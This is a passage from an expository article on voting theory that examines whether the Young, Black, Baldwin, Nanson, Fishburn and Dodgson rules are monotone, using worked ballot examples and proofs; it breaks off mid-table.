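D loses only to B, by 8 to 11. Only the eight DACEB voters rank D above B, so a group in which no rival beats D has at most 16 members. The DACEB voters and any eight of the other 11 (five ABCDE, two BADEC and four BEDAC) form such a group, because half of its members put D first, so no rival can get a majority against D.

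A loses only to D, by 7 to 12, so A's group can have at most 14 voters. The five voters removed must come from the four BEDAC and eight DACEB voters. At least three DACEB voters therefore remain, and together with the five ABCDE voters they are enough for A to beat B. B loses only to A, by 6 to 13, so seven of the 13 ABCDE and DACEB voters must be removed. No voter ranks C above A, so only the empty group works for C.

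D still wins when the two BADEC voters move A above B. B's score drops to 8, while A's stays at 14 because D is still the opponent that limits A's score.

The other change from the previous section, in which some BEDAC voters swap D and A, tests monotonicity, as it did for Simpson's rule. One swap raises A's score to 16, tying it with D. After a second, A scores 18 and D still scores 16, so A, already among the winners, becomes the only one. A third swap makes A the Condorcet winner with a score of 19. Young's rule elects the same candidates as Simpson's rule at every step.

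Under the strict version, D scores 15 on the original ballots, A 13 and B 11, so D wins again. E has no qualifying group, because only the BEDAC voters rank E above A, only the DACEB voters rank E above B, and these two sets of voters cannot each make up more than half of the same group.

### An easy proof for a score that is hard to compute

Rothe and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given candidate wins under the strict version is complete for parallel access to NP. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. The handbook chapter reports the same result for the weak version.

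Rothe and colleagues' proof starts from the hard problem of picking as many sets as possible from a collection so that no two share an element. They build an election with a candidate for each element and a voter for each set, who ranks the elements of that set above a candidate c. A large group of voters can make c its Condorcet winner only if its members' sets do not overlap, and c's score is one more than twice the largest number of non-overlapping sets. A fast method for computing Young scores would therefore also solve the set problem quickly. Even deciding whether any group at all makes a given candidate its strict Condorcet winner is NP-complete, according to *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025).

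Despite the worst case, the Young score can be computed by trying every group of voters when there are few voters, and by integer programming when there are few candidates. If voters place the candidates along the same line and prefer those closer to their favourite, a weak Condorcet winner always exists, and Young's rule elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners.

The monotonicity proof avoids the difficulty because it does not require finding the largest group. It compares each group before and after the lift. A lift can make a group start working for x but never stop, and it can make a group stop working for a rival but never start. This holds for every group, including the largest.

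This reasoning holds because whether a group works for x depends only on which candidates each member ranks below x, not on how far below they are. The ballots yxab and yabx differ in x's contests with a and b, but each counts as one vote for y against x, although x is directly below y on the first and three places below on the second. Lifting x can only add candidates to the set below x, and can only remove x from the set below a rival. Dodgson's rule also measures how close a candidate is to being a Condorcet winner, but it counts swaps of neighbours on the ballots, so distance matters there.

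## Black's rule: the Condorcet winner first, then the Borda count

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the most Borda points. Unlike Simpson's and Young's rules, it does not measure how close each candidate comes to being the Condorcet winner. Changing a few ballots can switch the rule from one method to the other, and the two methods can favour different candidates. Even so, a winner who gains votes never loses because of such a switch, and the reason extends to many other two-stage rules.

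### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's rival at the French Academy of Sciences, presented his method there in 1770. With m candidates, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The candidate with the highest total wins. A ballot gives x one point for every candidate it ranks below x, so

Borda(x) = the sum of C(x,y) over all y other than x.

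This is the sum of x's row in the table of head-to-head counts, whereas the Simpson score is the smallest entry in that row.

The average Borda total is n(m−1)/2. A Condorcet winner always scores above this average because it gets more than n/2 votes against each of its m−1 rivals, but it may not have the highest total. Suppose three voters cast abc and two cast bca. Candidate a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, but b has 7 points and a has 6. Candidate b scores higher because the bca voters rank b two places above a, while the abc voters rank a only one place above b.

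Duncan Black proposed this compromise in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). Barberà and Bossert (2025) explain in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* that Black thought Condorcet's principle should prevail whenever a Condorcet winner exists, and used Borda's method only when there is none. On the five ballots above, Black's rule elects a.

### Why the switch cannot hurt a winner

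*Black's rule is monotone and has the no-new-winners property.* Suppose that x is a winner and some voters lift x.

1. If x was the Condorcet winner, x still is, and so is still the only winner.
2. If there was no Condorcet winner, x had the highest Borda total, alone or tied. As the first section showed, lifting x cannot make a rival the Condorcet winner, so x is the only candidate who can become one.
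3. If x does become the Condorcet winner, x wins alone.
4. If no one does, the Borda totals decide again. The lift raises x's total by at least one point and raises no one else's. Since x had at least as many points as every rival, x now has strictly more, and wins alone.

In every case, x is the sole winner after the lift. Black's rule therefore satisfies positive responsiveness, which Copeland's and Simpson's rules fail with three candidates. Since no ties remain after the lift, the method used to break them before it makes no difference.

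Shvydun (2015), in *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions*, also gives a proof that Black's rule is monotone, but it omits step 3, the case in which the rule changes method. The conclusion is still correct once that case is added.

The switch can also go from the Condorcet winner to the Borda count, but only when voters lift a losing candidate. Suppose one of the three abc voters moves c to the top. Now c beats a by 3 to 2, which creates a cycle, and the Borda totals are 6 for b, 5 for a and 4 for c, so b replaces a as the winner. Monotonicity allows this because it applies only when the winner gains support.

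### The 19 ballots

The 19-ballot example has no Condorcet winner either before or after the two BADEC voters move A above B, so the Borda totals decide.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 54 | 56 |
| **B** | 39 | 37 |
| **C** | 26 | 26 |
| **D** | 49 | 49 |
| **E** | 22 | 22 |

Black's rule elects A both times, whereas Simpson's and Young's rules elect D. A's 19–0 win over C counts toward its Borda score. Since A wins on the original ballots, the change tests the monotonicity of Black's rule.

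The switch between methods can decide the result. Suppose two of the BEDAC voters move D to the top instead. D now beats B by 10 to 9 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects D even though A still has 54 Borda points to D's 53. The switch helps the candidate whom the voters lifted, as step 2 requires. It also rewards these two voters for ranking D above their real favourite, B, and *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) constructs an election in which a single voter can gain in this way.

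### The general lemma

The proof uses the Borda count only in step 4. The same reasoning therefore works for any rule R in the second stage.

*Let a rule elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the winners under R. If R is monotone, so is the combined rule. If R also has the no-new-winners property, so does the combined rule.*

Steps 1 to 3 stay as they are. In step 4, x still wins because R is monotone, and no new candidate ties with x because R adds no new winners after a lift. R needs these properties only when there is a Condorcet winner neither before nor after the lift, since R has no influence otherwise.

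Plurality, for instance, could replace the Borda count. The argument also covers a variant of Black's rule that Woodall attributes to Fishburn, in which all weak Condorcet winners tie if there are any, and otherwise the Borda count decides. Lifting x cannot stop x from being a weak Condorcet winner or turn a rival into one. The variant and Black's rule can elect different candidates. On the four ballots of Brams and Fishburn from the first section (xyabc, xybac, cbaxy and yacbx), x is the only weak Condorcet winner, so the variant elects x. Black's rule elects y, which has 10 Borda points to x's 9.

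Since any monotone rule would serve in the second stage, the lemma gives no reason to choose Borda's. In 1978, Young and Levenglick similarly called Black's proposal "somewhat ad hoc" because it does not start from properties that an election method should have. Barberà and Bossert answer with what they believe is the first set of properties that singles out Black's rule. One of these properties applies when there is no Condorcet winner and concerns two candidates x and y. If one voter lowers x by one place and another raises x by one place, and neither moves x past y, then x and y must keep their relative order in the result. Rearranging ballots in this way can create a Condorcet winner partway through the proof, and Black's rule would then stop using the Borda count. To prevent this, they place a cycle of extra candidates at the top of every ballot and require that the extra candidates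 not affect the order of the others.

### Elimination rules: Baldwin's and Nanson's

Two older rules combine Condorcet and Borda by eliminating candidates in rounds. Baldwin's rule drops the candidate with the lowest Borda total, recounts the points without that candidate, and repeats. Nanson's rule, from 1883, drops every candidate whose total is at or below the average in each round. Both are Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner's Borda total is above the average in every round, but neither is monotone.

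The names of Nanson's and Baldwin's rules are easily confused. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*, point out that Fishburn's 1977 paper uses Nanson's name for Baldwin's rule. His 20-voter counterexample therefore applies to Baldwin's rule.

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | abc | abc |
| 5 | bca | bca |
| 5 | cab | cab |
| 2 | cba | cab |
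| Borda totals | a 21, b 20, c 19 | a 23, b 18, c 19 |
| Drops out first | c | b |
| Final contest | a beats b, 13–7 | c beats a, 12–8 |

When candidate a gains two points from b, b falls below c and drops out. Candidate a then faces c, the only rival who beats a, and loses the election. Black's rule elects a both before and after the change.

Step 4 of the proof fails for Baldwin's rule. Under Black's rule, lifting x cannot lower x's final total or raise a rival's. But Baldwin's final totals cover only the contests between the remaining candidates, and a lift can change who remains. In the example, c's final total is its 12 votes against a, which would not have counted if b had survived.

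Checking for a Condorcet winner first would not help, since both rules already elect any Condorcet winner. Like any Condorcet-consistent rule, they can violate monotonicity only when there is no Condorcet winner. This limits how often violations can occur with three candidates, where 93.75% of elections have a Condorcet winner if every distribution of ballots is equally likely, according to a figure that Felsenthal and Nurmi quote.

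Felsenthal and Nurmi also prove that Nanson's rule is monotonic with three candidates. When voters lift a winner x, x's total rises, no other total rises and the average stays the same, so any rival that survives the first round also survived it before. If a rival survives alongside x, x was already at least level with that rival in the final contest before the lift. This fits a result in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* that, with three candidates, Nanson's rule always chooses from among Simpson's winners.

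The protection no longer holds with four candidates, because there can be more than one round of recounting. With 43 ballots, 9 abdc, 5 acbd, 2 acdb, 5 bacd, 9 bdca and 13 cadb, the average is 64.5 points, and only d, with 42, drops out. The recount gives a 50 points, c 42 and b 37. The average is now 43, so b and c drop out and a wins. If the five bacd voters move a to the top, b falls from 65 points to 60 in the first count and drops out with d. This leaves a against c, and c wins by 22 to 21.

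### Narrowing the field without recounting

In 1803 the French scholar Pierre Daunou proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise, as Barberà and Bossert describe it, holding a plurality vote after removing any candidate who loses to every other. Plurality is monotone, but recounting after an exclusion can break monotonicity here too, as these 15 ballots show: 5 abcd, 4 bcda, 2 cdab, 2 cadb and 2 dbca.

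Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, while d loses to b and c but beats a by 8 to 7. No candidate loses to all the others, so no one is eliminated, and a wins with five first places against four each for b and c and two for d. If one cdab voter moves a above d, d loses to all the others and is eliminated. The two dbca ballots then count for b, who wins with six first places to a's five.

The same ballots are a counterexample to Woodall's claim that holding a plurality vote within the top tier satisfies mono-raise. The top tier is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. It contains all four candidates before the change and only a, b and c afterwards, so a loses in the same way.

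An example in Electowiki's *Black's method* gives a reason to want some such restriction for Black's rule. It has three voters and eight candidates, with ballots equivalent to abxdefgc, bcxdefga and caxdefgb. Candidates a, b and c form a cycle, and each of them beats x by 2 to 1. But x comes third on every ballot and gets 15 Borda points, while a, b and c get 13 each, so Black's rule elects x. Electowiki suggests a variant that always elects someone from the top tier.

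Such a variant can be monotone if it keeps the original Borda totals. Suppose it elects the top-tier candidate with the highest total, counted over all candidates, and some voters lift a winner x.

1. The members of the old top tier still beat everyone outside it, since x is a member and x's contests can only improve. So the new top tier lies within the old one.
2. x is still in it. Otherwise everyone in the new top tier would beat x after the lift, and so would have beaten x before it. That smaller group would then already have beaten everyone outside it, and x would not have been in the old top tier.
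3. x's total has risen and no rival's has, so x wins alone.

Keeping the original first-place counts after excluding d would also have kept a ahead of b on the 15 ballots, by five to four.

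## Fishburn's rule: monotone until ties are broken

Fishburn's rule also eliminates candidates, but by comparing their defeats. Let L(x) be the set of candidates who beat x. Candidate a eliminates candidate b if L(a) is a proper subset of L(b), meaning that everyone who beats a also beats b, and someone beats b without beating a. The winners are the candidates nobody eliminates.

Fishburn's rule always elects at least one candidate, because no candidate can eliminate one with the shortest list. A Condorcet winner has an empty list and appears on every other candidate's list, so it eliminates all others. Weak Condorcet winners also have empty lists, so when any exist, the rule elects exactly those candidates. The rule never elects a candidate z whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate y. Any candidate that beats y beats z by at least as much, and y beats z, so y eliminates z.

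### Covering and the uncovered set

A close relative of this rule in political science is the *uncovered set*, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 for elections without pairwise ties. In such elections, x *covers* y if x beats everyone y beats, and the uncovered set contains the candidates nobody covers. This matches Fishburn's definition because, without ties, any candidate x beats every other candidate who does not beat x.

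Electowiki's *Uncovered set* also gives an equivalent description that is often easier to use. Without tied contests, x is uncovered if, for every rival y, x beats y or beats someone who beats y.

This description shows how often Fishburn's rule produces ties. Suppose no contest is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, and let x be any winner.

1. Some candidates beat x. Apply Fishburn's rule to that group alone and let y be one of its winners.
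2. Within the group, y beats each other member or beats someone who does.
3. Everyone outside the group, apart from x, loses to x, and y beats x. So y reaches them in two steps.
4. Hence y is a winner of the whole election, and y beats x.

When the number of voters is odd and there is no Condorcet winner, every winner under Fishburn's rule loses to another winner. There are then at least three winners, so the rule always needs a tie-break.

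When some contests are tied, the definitions of covering can disagree. Miller (2006), in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, lists ten versions, some of which differ only in whether two candidates with identical records cover each other. A typing error gave the 1980 paper a definition that Miller had not intended. Miller considers Richard McKelvey's 1986 version the most authoritative. *Uncovered Sets* traces the same version to a 1983 paper by Georges Bordes, but credits McKelvey with developing the idea.

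Four of these versions differ on the ballots abc, abc, bca and cab. Candidate a beats b by 3 to 1, b beats c by 3 to 1, and a and c tie.

| Version | x eliminates y if | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Fishburn | everyone who beats x beats y, and someone beats y but not x | a |
| Gillies | x beats y, and everyone who beats x beats y | a, c |
| Bordes | x beats y, and x beats everyone y beats | a, b |
| McKelvey | both the Gillies and the Bordes conditions hold | a, b, c |

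These results match the outcomes Brandt and colleagues tabulate for three candidates in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice*. Candidate a is the only weak Condorcet winner, and only Fishburn's version elects a alone. The other three versions let x eliminate y only if x beats y, so a cannot eliminate c, which it ties.

### Why lifting a winner cannot remove it

*Fishburn's rule is monotone.* Suppose x is a winner and some voters lift x. Let L(z) be the list of candidates who beat z before the lift, and L′(z) the list afterwards.

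1. The lift changes only contests that involve x, and only in x's favour. So L′(x) is contained in L(x).
2. A rival's list can gain x but cannot lose anyone. So L(z) is contained in L′(z) for every rival z.
3. Suppose that z eliminates x after the lift. Then L′(z) is contained in L′(x) and is shorter.
4. Putting these together, L(z) is contained in L′(z), which is strictly contained in L′(x), which is contained in L(x). So z already eliminated x before the lift.

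Since nobody eliminated x before, nobody does afterwards. The proof allows for tied contests.

Monotonicity guarantees only that a winner x stays in the winning set after gaining support, and the added support may not bring x any closer to winning alone. The documentation of *Uncovered Set* in pref_voting, a software library for voting rules, gives an example with one acb ballot, two bac and two cba. The three candidates form a cycle and all win. If one cba voter moves a from last place to first, b still beats a by 3 to 2, so the cycle remains and all three still tie.

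### How a new winner enters

Lifting a winner never added a rival to the winning set under Copeland's, Simpson's, Young's or Black's rule, but it can under Fishburn's. In the smallest example, three voters rank four candidates bacd, dacb and cbda. The first voter then moves a above b, changing the ballot to abcd.

| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | b wins 2–1 | a wins 2–1 |
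| a against c | a wins 2–1 | a wins 2–1 |
| a against d | d wins 2–1 | d wins 2–1 |
| b against c | c wins 2–1 | c wins 2–1 |
| b against d | b wins 2–1 | b wins 2–1 |
| c against d | c wins 2–1 | c wins 2–1 |

Only the contest between a and b changes. The lists of defeats follow from the table.

| | Loses to, before | Result before | Loses to, after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | b, d | wins | d | wins |
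| **b** | c | wins | a, c | out: c eliminates b |
| **c** | a | wins | a | wins |
| **d** | b, c | out: b eliminates d | b, c | wins |

The winning set changes from {a, b, c} to {a, c, d}. Candidate a stays in, as the proof requires, but d enters without gaining a vote. Suppose ties are broken in the order d, a, b, c. Before the change, d is not among the winners, so a is elected. Afterwards d is elected, so a loses because a voter who ranks d last on both ballots moved a up.

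Letting a designated voter break ties does no better than using a fixed order. If the voter with the ballot dacb breaks ties, that voter chooses a before the change and d after it.

In the two-step description, d needs a route to b, who beats d. Before the change d had none, because d beats only a, and a lost to b. Once a beats b, d can reach b through a. A candidate who gains a victory can thus create a route for any rival who beats that candidate.

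More generally, suppose there are no tied contests, and y eliminated z before the lift but no longer does. Only x can have joined y's list, so x must now beat y and lose to z. Without ties, therefore, a new winner can enter only if x overtakes another candidate and loses to the new winner. If contests can tie, y's list can also grow until it equals z's, which ends the elimination even if x beats z.

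This example is new, but closely related work has been published. The four-candidate example on Electowiki's page has the same pattern of results as the ballots before the change, with different names, but the page uses it only to illustrate covering and does not change any ballots. An impossibility result about uncovered candidates, discussed below, is more relevant.

### Which elections are affected

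Breaking ties by a fixed order can make Fishburn's rule non-monotone only when there are at least four candidates. With three, Brandt and colleagues find that the rule always elects the same candidates as Llull's version of Copeland's rule, which elects those with the fewest defeats. The proof for Copeland's rule covers Llull's version, so raising a winner cannot add new winners, and breaking ties by a fixed order preserves monotonicity.

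With four or more candidates, Fishburn's rule violates monotonicity for some ballots under every fixed tie-breaking order. In the example, a loses only under orders that place d first and a second. But Fishburn's rule ignores the candidates' names, so for any order, the first candidate can take the role of d and the second the role of a. Further candidates can go at the bottom of every ballot, where a, b, c and d eliminate them. Adding pairs of opposite ballots, such as abcd and dcba, leaves every majority unchanged, so the example extends to any odd number of voters of three or more.

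In *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, Sanver and Zwicker (2006) point out that when a rule is tested with a fixed tie-breaking order, a failure may have more to do with how the rule combines with the order than with the rule itself. Here the order is not at fault, since no choice of order avoids the problem. Sanver and Zwicker (2012) also explain that, for properties such as monotonicity, methods that compare sets of winners can disagree with methods that break ties first.

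The three ballots have no tied contests, so they also count against the Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey versions. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that Fishburn's rule satisfies the reordering condition when a fixed order or a designated voter breaks ties. The ballots do not violate that condition, so they do not contradict this result.

In arguing for his own rule in 1977, Fishburn compared it with the others before tie-breaking. At that stage it satisfies monotonicity, as Copeland's and Simpson's rules do. In an election that must fill one seat, Fishburn's rule is at a disadvantage to both, which matters more because it produces ties so often.

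### The 19 ballots

The 19-ballot example does not show the problem. A, B and D each lose only once, to another of the three, so none of them eliminates another, and all three eliminate C and E.

| | Loses to, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | D | wins |
| **B** | A | wins |
| **C** | A, B, D | out |
| **D** | B | wins |
| **E** | A, B, C, D | out |

Moving A above B on the two BADEC ballots changes no contest result, so the winners are A, B and D before and after, and a fixed tie-breaking order elects the same candidate both times. Lifting A could not have added C or E to the winners, because A beats both and, with an odd number of voters, a new winner must beat the lifted candidate.

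### Leaving the result as a set

The simplest response is to return the whole winning set without breaking ties, because the monotonicity proof applies in full to that set. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer argue that fair rules cannot avoid every tie, so a voting rule may reasonably return several winners and let a lottery, a chairperson or a committee decide. They note that some American states settle tied elections by lot and that the Vice President breaks ties in the Senate.

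This approach suits a committee drawing up a shortlist. For a single seat, someone must still choose one winner, and that choice can reintroduce the violation. For example, a chairperson who prefers d to a, and a to the rest, would pick a from {a, b, c} and d from {a, c, d}, just as the fixed order did.

### Using a lottery

On the three ballots, an equal lottery does no harm, because there are three winners before and after, so a's chance of election stays at one third. But lifting a winner can also enlarge the winning set. This happens with a fifth candidate, e, and the ballots baecd, daecb and cbdae. Before a winner is lifted, a loses to b and d; b loses to c; c loses to a and e; d loses to b and c; and e loses to a, b and d. So b eliminates d and a eliminates e, which leaves a, b and c.

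Now the first voter moves a above b. Then a loses only to d, while b loses to a and c. Candidate b still survives, because c also loses to e and so c's list is not contained in b's. Candidate d wins as before, and a still eliminates e. The winners are a, b, c and d, and a's chance falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Fishburn's rule with an equal lottery therefore fails what Woodall calls mono-raise.

Moving up on a ballot can reduce a candidate's chance of election even more if ties are broken by drawing a ballot at random and electing the winner it ranks highest. Suppose that of 17 voters, 8 vote dacb, 5 vote bacd and 4 vote cbda. The contests have the same results as on the three ballots, so the winners are a, b and c. The dacb voters rank a highest among these, which gives a an 8 in 17 chance. If one bacd voter moves a to the top, the winners become a, c and d. The dacb voters rank d highest among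 these, so a's chance drops to 5 in 17.

### Breaking ties with another monotone rule

Fishburn's rule is monotone, but using another monotone rule to choose among its winners can make the combined rule non-monotone. The same 17 ballots show this for three familiar rules. In the table, Borda totals and Simpson scores use the full ballots, with all four candidates, and the plurality vote counts each ballot for the Fishburn winner it ranks highest.

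| Rule for choosing among the winners | Before | Elected | After one bacd voter moves a up | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | a 26, b 23, c 25 | a | a 27, c 25, d 28 | d |
| Simpson | a 5, b 5, c 4 | a, b | a 5, c 4, d 8 | d |
| Plurality | a 8, b 5, c 4 | a | a 5, c 4, d 8 | d |

Lifting a does not lower its Borda or Simpson score. Instead, a loses because its gain over b makes d eligible to win, and d already had the highest score. Restricting Borda's rule to the top tier avoids this problem, because lifting a member of the top tier never adds candidates to the tier.

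Other rules share this difficulty. A method is *independent of covered alternatives* if it always elects an uncovered candidate and uses only the voters' preferences among the uncovered candidates. Electowiki states that such a method violates monotonicity if adding ballots that rank a candidate first can always settle a perfect tie in that candidate's favour. *Puzzle #??: Independence from covered alternatives & monotonicity* sets the proof as an exercise, for both deterministic and randomized methods. The three-ballot example provides a short proof.

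1. Take two copies each of bacd, dacb and cbda, and add one ballot dabc. The extra ballot changes no contest result, so the uncovered candidates are a, b and c.
2. Among these, the six original ballots read bac, acb and cba, twice each, which is a perfect three-way tie. The extra ballot ranks a highest of the three, so a wins.
3. Now both bacd voters move a above b. The uncovered candidates are a, c and d, and the six ballots read acd, dac and cda, twice each. This is again a perfect tie.
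4. The extra ballot ranks d highest of these three, so d wins, and a has lost by gaining two votes.

### Tie-breaks that preserve monotonicity

One way to escape the impossibility result is to count defeats by eliminated candidates too. If y eliminates z, then y has fewer defeats than z, so the candidates with the fewest defeats are always among Fishburn's winners. Choosing those candidates from the winning set gives Llull's rule, which is monotone and has the no-new-winners property. On the 17 ballots, b and c have one defeat each and a has two, one of them by the eliminated d, so a was never the winner and could not lose that position.

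Llull's rule still ties often, but many of these ties can be broken by ranking candidates by fewest defeats and then ranking those with equally many by Simpson score. Lifting x cannot add to x's defeats or lower its Simpson score, and it cannot improve a rival's result on either measure. The score argument from the first section therefore applies to the combined ranking, and a fixed order can settle any remaining ties without breaking monotonicity. Borda totals would work equally well in place of Simpson scores. On the original 19 ballots, A, B and D have one defeat each, and Simpson's score then selects D while Borda's selects A. Either combination always elects one of Fishburn's winners, without using Fishburn's rule itself.

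Another remedy is to widen the set instead of narrowing it. The top tier, which Brandt and Lederer call the top cycle, is monotone and gains no new members when voters raise one of its members, so any fixed order can break ties within it without losing monotonicity. On the three ballots, the top tier contains all four candidates before and after the change, so the order d, a, b, c elects d both times, and moving up does not hurt a.

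However, the top tier can include a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. With the ballots abcd, bcda and cdab, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so all four are in the top tier. If the tie-breaking order starts with d, then d wins although all three voters prefer c. Fishburn's rule would have excluded d. Brandt and Lederer consider this drawback tolerable, since most real elections have a Condorcet winner and unanimous preferences become rare as the electorate grows. In a small committee, where one extra vote can change the result of a contest and all members may well agree on a pair of options, ranking by fewest defeats is the safer choice.

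## Dodgson's rule: why it fails

Dodgson's rule is the only one of the six that violates monotonicity before any tie-breaking. A candidate can lose by gaining support even when there is a single winner both before and after the change, whereas under Fishburn's rule this can happen only when a tie has to be broken. The Dodgson score measures how far a candidate has to move up the ballots to become the Condorcet winner, and when the current winner moves up, a rival's distance can shrink.

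### The Dodgson score

A swap exchanges two neighbouring candidates on one ballot. The Dodgson score of x is the smallest number of swaps that makes x the Condorcet winner, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. The most efficient way to help x is always to move it up. Moving x up k places on a ballot takes k swaps and gains x one vote against each of the k candidates it passes. A Condorcet winner scores 0 and everyone else scores at least 1, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent.

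If x does not beat y, let x's *missing votes* against y be the number of voters who would have to switch to ranking x above y for x to beat y. With 19 voters, a candidate who has 7 votes against a rival is missing 3, since 10 make a majority. Each swap supplies at most one missing vote, so x's Dodgson score is at least the total of x's missing votes. It is higher when x has to climb past candidates whom x already beats.

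The table in the first section described a different version, in which a candidate needs only to beat or tie every rival. *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (2022) calls this the weak Dodgson rule. The two versions are identical when the number of voters is odd, but can elect different candidates when it is even. On the four ballots of Brams and Fishburn (xyabc, xybac, cbaxy and yacbx), x beats y and ties with a, b and c. Under the weak version, x scores 0 and wins. Under the strict version, x needs one more vote against each of a, b and c, which takes three swaps. y needs only two swaps to beat x, so y wins. From here on, "Dodgson's rule" means the strict version.

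Computing the Dodgson score is NP-hard. *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2014) describes Dodgson's rule as the first voting rule for which finding the winner was proved to be NP-hard.

### What Dodgson himself proposed

Charles Lutwidge Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, was a mathematician at Christ Church, Oxford, and a member of its Governing Body. Between 1873 and 1876 he wrote three pamphlets for his colleagues on how a committee should vote. Mclean (2019), in *Voting*, reports that Dodgson knew nothing of Borda or Condorcet. The college library owned the volume containing Borda's method, but nobody had cut its pages.

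In his 1873 pamphlet, Dodgson recommended a form of the Borda count. In 1874 he switched to electing the Condorcet winner and mentioned the Borda count only as something that might help when other means had failed. In *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* and its online appendix, Green-Armytage (2023) treats this fallback as an anticipation of Black's rule.

The third pamphlet, *A Method of Taking Votes* (1876), contains the idea behind the modern rule. If the majorities form a cycle, the chairman tells the meeting how many changes of votes each candidate would need to beat every other. The electors may then alter their ballots. If the cycle still persists, Dodgson concluded, "there ought to be 'no Election.'" He used the number of changes to inform debate and to criticise other methods, never to pick the winner.

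One of Dodgson's examples has 11 electors: 2 vote adcb, 2 abdc, 2 bcad, 1 bdca, 3 cbda and 1 dcba. Candidate a has the most first places, but needs four changes to become the Condorcet winner. Candidate b needs only one, a swap with c on the dcba ballot. He thought that a plainly had a much weaker claim than b or c.

According to Green-Armytage, a 1973 work by Fishburn turned this measure into an election rule. *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Brandt, 2009) reports that Fishburn himself later said it might be "a bit unfair" to attach Dodgson's name to the rule. It is also unclear from the pamphlet whether Dodgson was counting swaps or missing votes. He illustrated the changes with swaps, but he gives the number of changes for every candidate in only four elections with four candidates, and in all of them the smallest number of swaps equals the number of missing votes.

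### The 19 ballots, step by step

Dodgson's rule fails in the 19-ballot example because the two counts differ. The ballots are 5 ABCDE, 2 BADEC, 4 BEDAC and 8 DACEB.

1. A loses only to D, by 7 to 12, and is missing three votes. D stands directly above A on all 12 ballots that rank D higher (BEDAC and DACEB), so each vote costs one swap. A's score is 3.
2. B loses only to A, by 6 to 13, and is missing four votes. A stands directly above B on the five ABCDE ballots, so B's score is 4.
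3. D loses only to B, by 8 to 11, and is missing just two votes. But on each of the 11 ballots that rank B above D, another candidate stands between them: C on ABCDE, A on BADEC and E on BEDAC. Each vote therefore costs two swaps, and D's score is 4.

A wins with a score of 3. Now the two BADEC voters move A above B, changing their ballots to ABDEC. A still loses to D by 7 to 12 and still needs three swaps. The two extra votes against B don't help A, who was already beating B. But B now stands directly above D on those two ballots, so D can gain the two votes it needs against B with one swap each. D's score drops to 2, and D wins.

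| | Missing votes, before | Dodgson score, before | Missing votes, after | Dodgson score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| **D** | 2 | 4 | 2 | **2** |
| **E** | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If only one of the two voters makes the change, D needs three swaps and ties with A. When the second voter makes it too, A loses. The choice of version and the tie-breaking method don't affect the result, because the number of voters is odd and both elections have a single winner.

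The problem also persists in a larger electorate where every ballot is copied many times. Before the change, A needs about 2.5 swaps per copy, D 3 and B 3.5, since each must make up half of a losing margin. After the change, D needs about 1.5, A 2.5 and B 5.5. Fishburn's limit version of the rule therefore also elects A before the change and D after it.

### How a lift can shorten a rival's climb

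Suppose that a ballot ranks y directly above x, with z somewhere below both. To pass y, z must first pass everyone in between, including x. If the voter lifts x above y, z can pass y with one swap fewer. This helps z whenever z needs more votes against y but not against x. Caragiannis and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that the lift may help a candidate further down the ballot without helping the one who rises, because that candidate already beats the one it passes.

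In the example, x is A, y is B and z is D. D needs no extra votes against A, and A needs no extra votes against B, so the lift only brings D closer to B. Young's rule does not depend on such distances.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that lifting one candidate can at most halve a rival's Dodgson score, which limits how much the rival can gain.

1. Let x be the lifted candidate and z a rival, and take a cheapest set of climbs that makes z the Condorcet winner after the lift.
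2. Consider a ballot on which z climbs k places. On the same ballot before the lift, z can pass the same candidates with at most k + 1 swaps, because x is the only one who can be newly in the way.
3. Since k is at least 1 on every ballot that z uses, k + 1 is at most 2k. Adding up the ballots, z's old score is at most twice its new one.

It follows that if x wins before the lift and z wins after it, x then needs at most twice as many swaps as z. The lift does not raise x's score, which was no higher than z's old score, and z's old score is at most twice its new one. In the 19-ballot example, the rival's score falls by half, the most it can, from 4 to 2, and A's score of 3 is less than twice the rival's new score.

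### Two examples with four candidates

Dodgson's rule can violate monotonicity with four candidates and six voters. The *Dodgson* page of the pref_voting library lists an example with candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three voters rank them 1320, and the other three rank them 2013, 2310 and 3201.

Candidate 1 beats 0 and 3 but ties with 2, so it needs one more vote against 2. Every ballot that ranks 2 above 1 has another candidate between them, so gaining that vote takes two swaps. Candidate 3 loses only to 1, by 2 to 4, and can gain the two votes it needs by swapping places with 1 on two 1320 ballots. Candidates 1 and 3 therefore tie with a score of 2, while candidate 2 scores 3 and candidate 0 scores at least 9.

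Now the voter with the ballot 2310 moves 3 above 2, making it 3210. Candidate 3 already beat 2, so its score is still two swaps. Candidate 1 is now directly below 2 on that ballot and needs only one swap, so 1 wins alone and 3 no longer wins.

This example depends on the strict definition. Under the tie-or-beat version, candidate 1 loses to nobody, so it needs no extra votes, and it wins alone both before and after the change.

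An older example, which Brandt takes from a 1982 paper by Fishburn, has 43 voters and works under both versions.

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | CADB | CADB |
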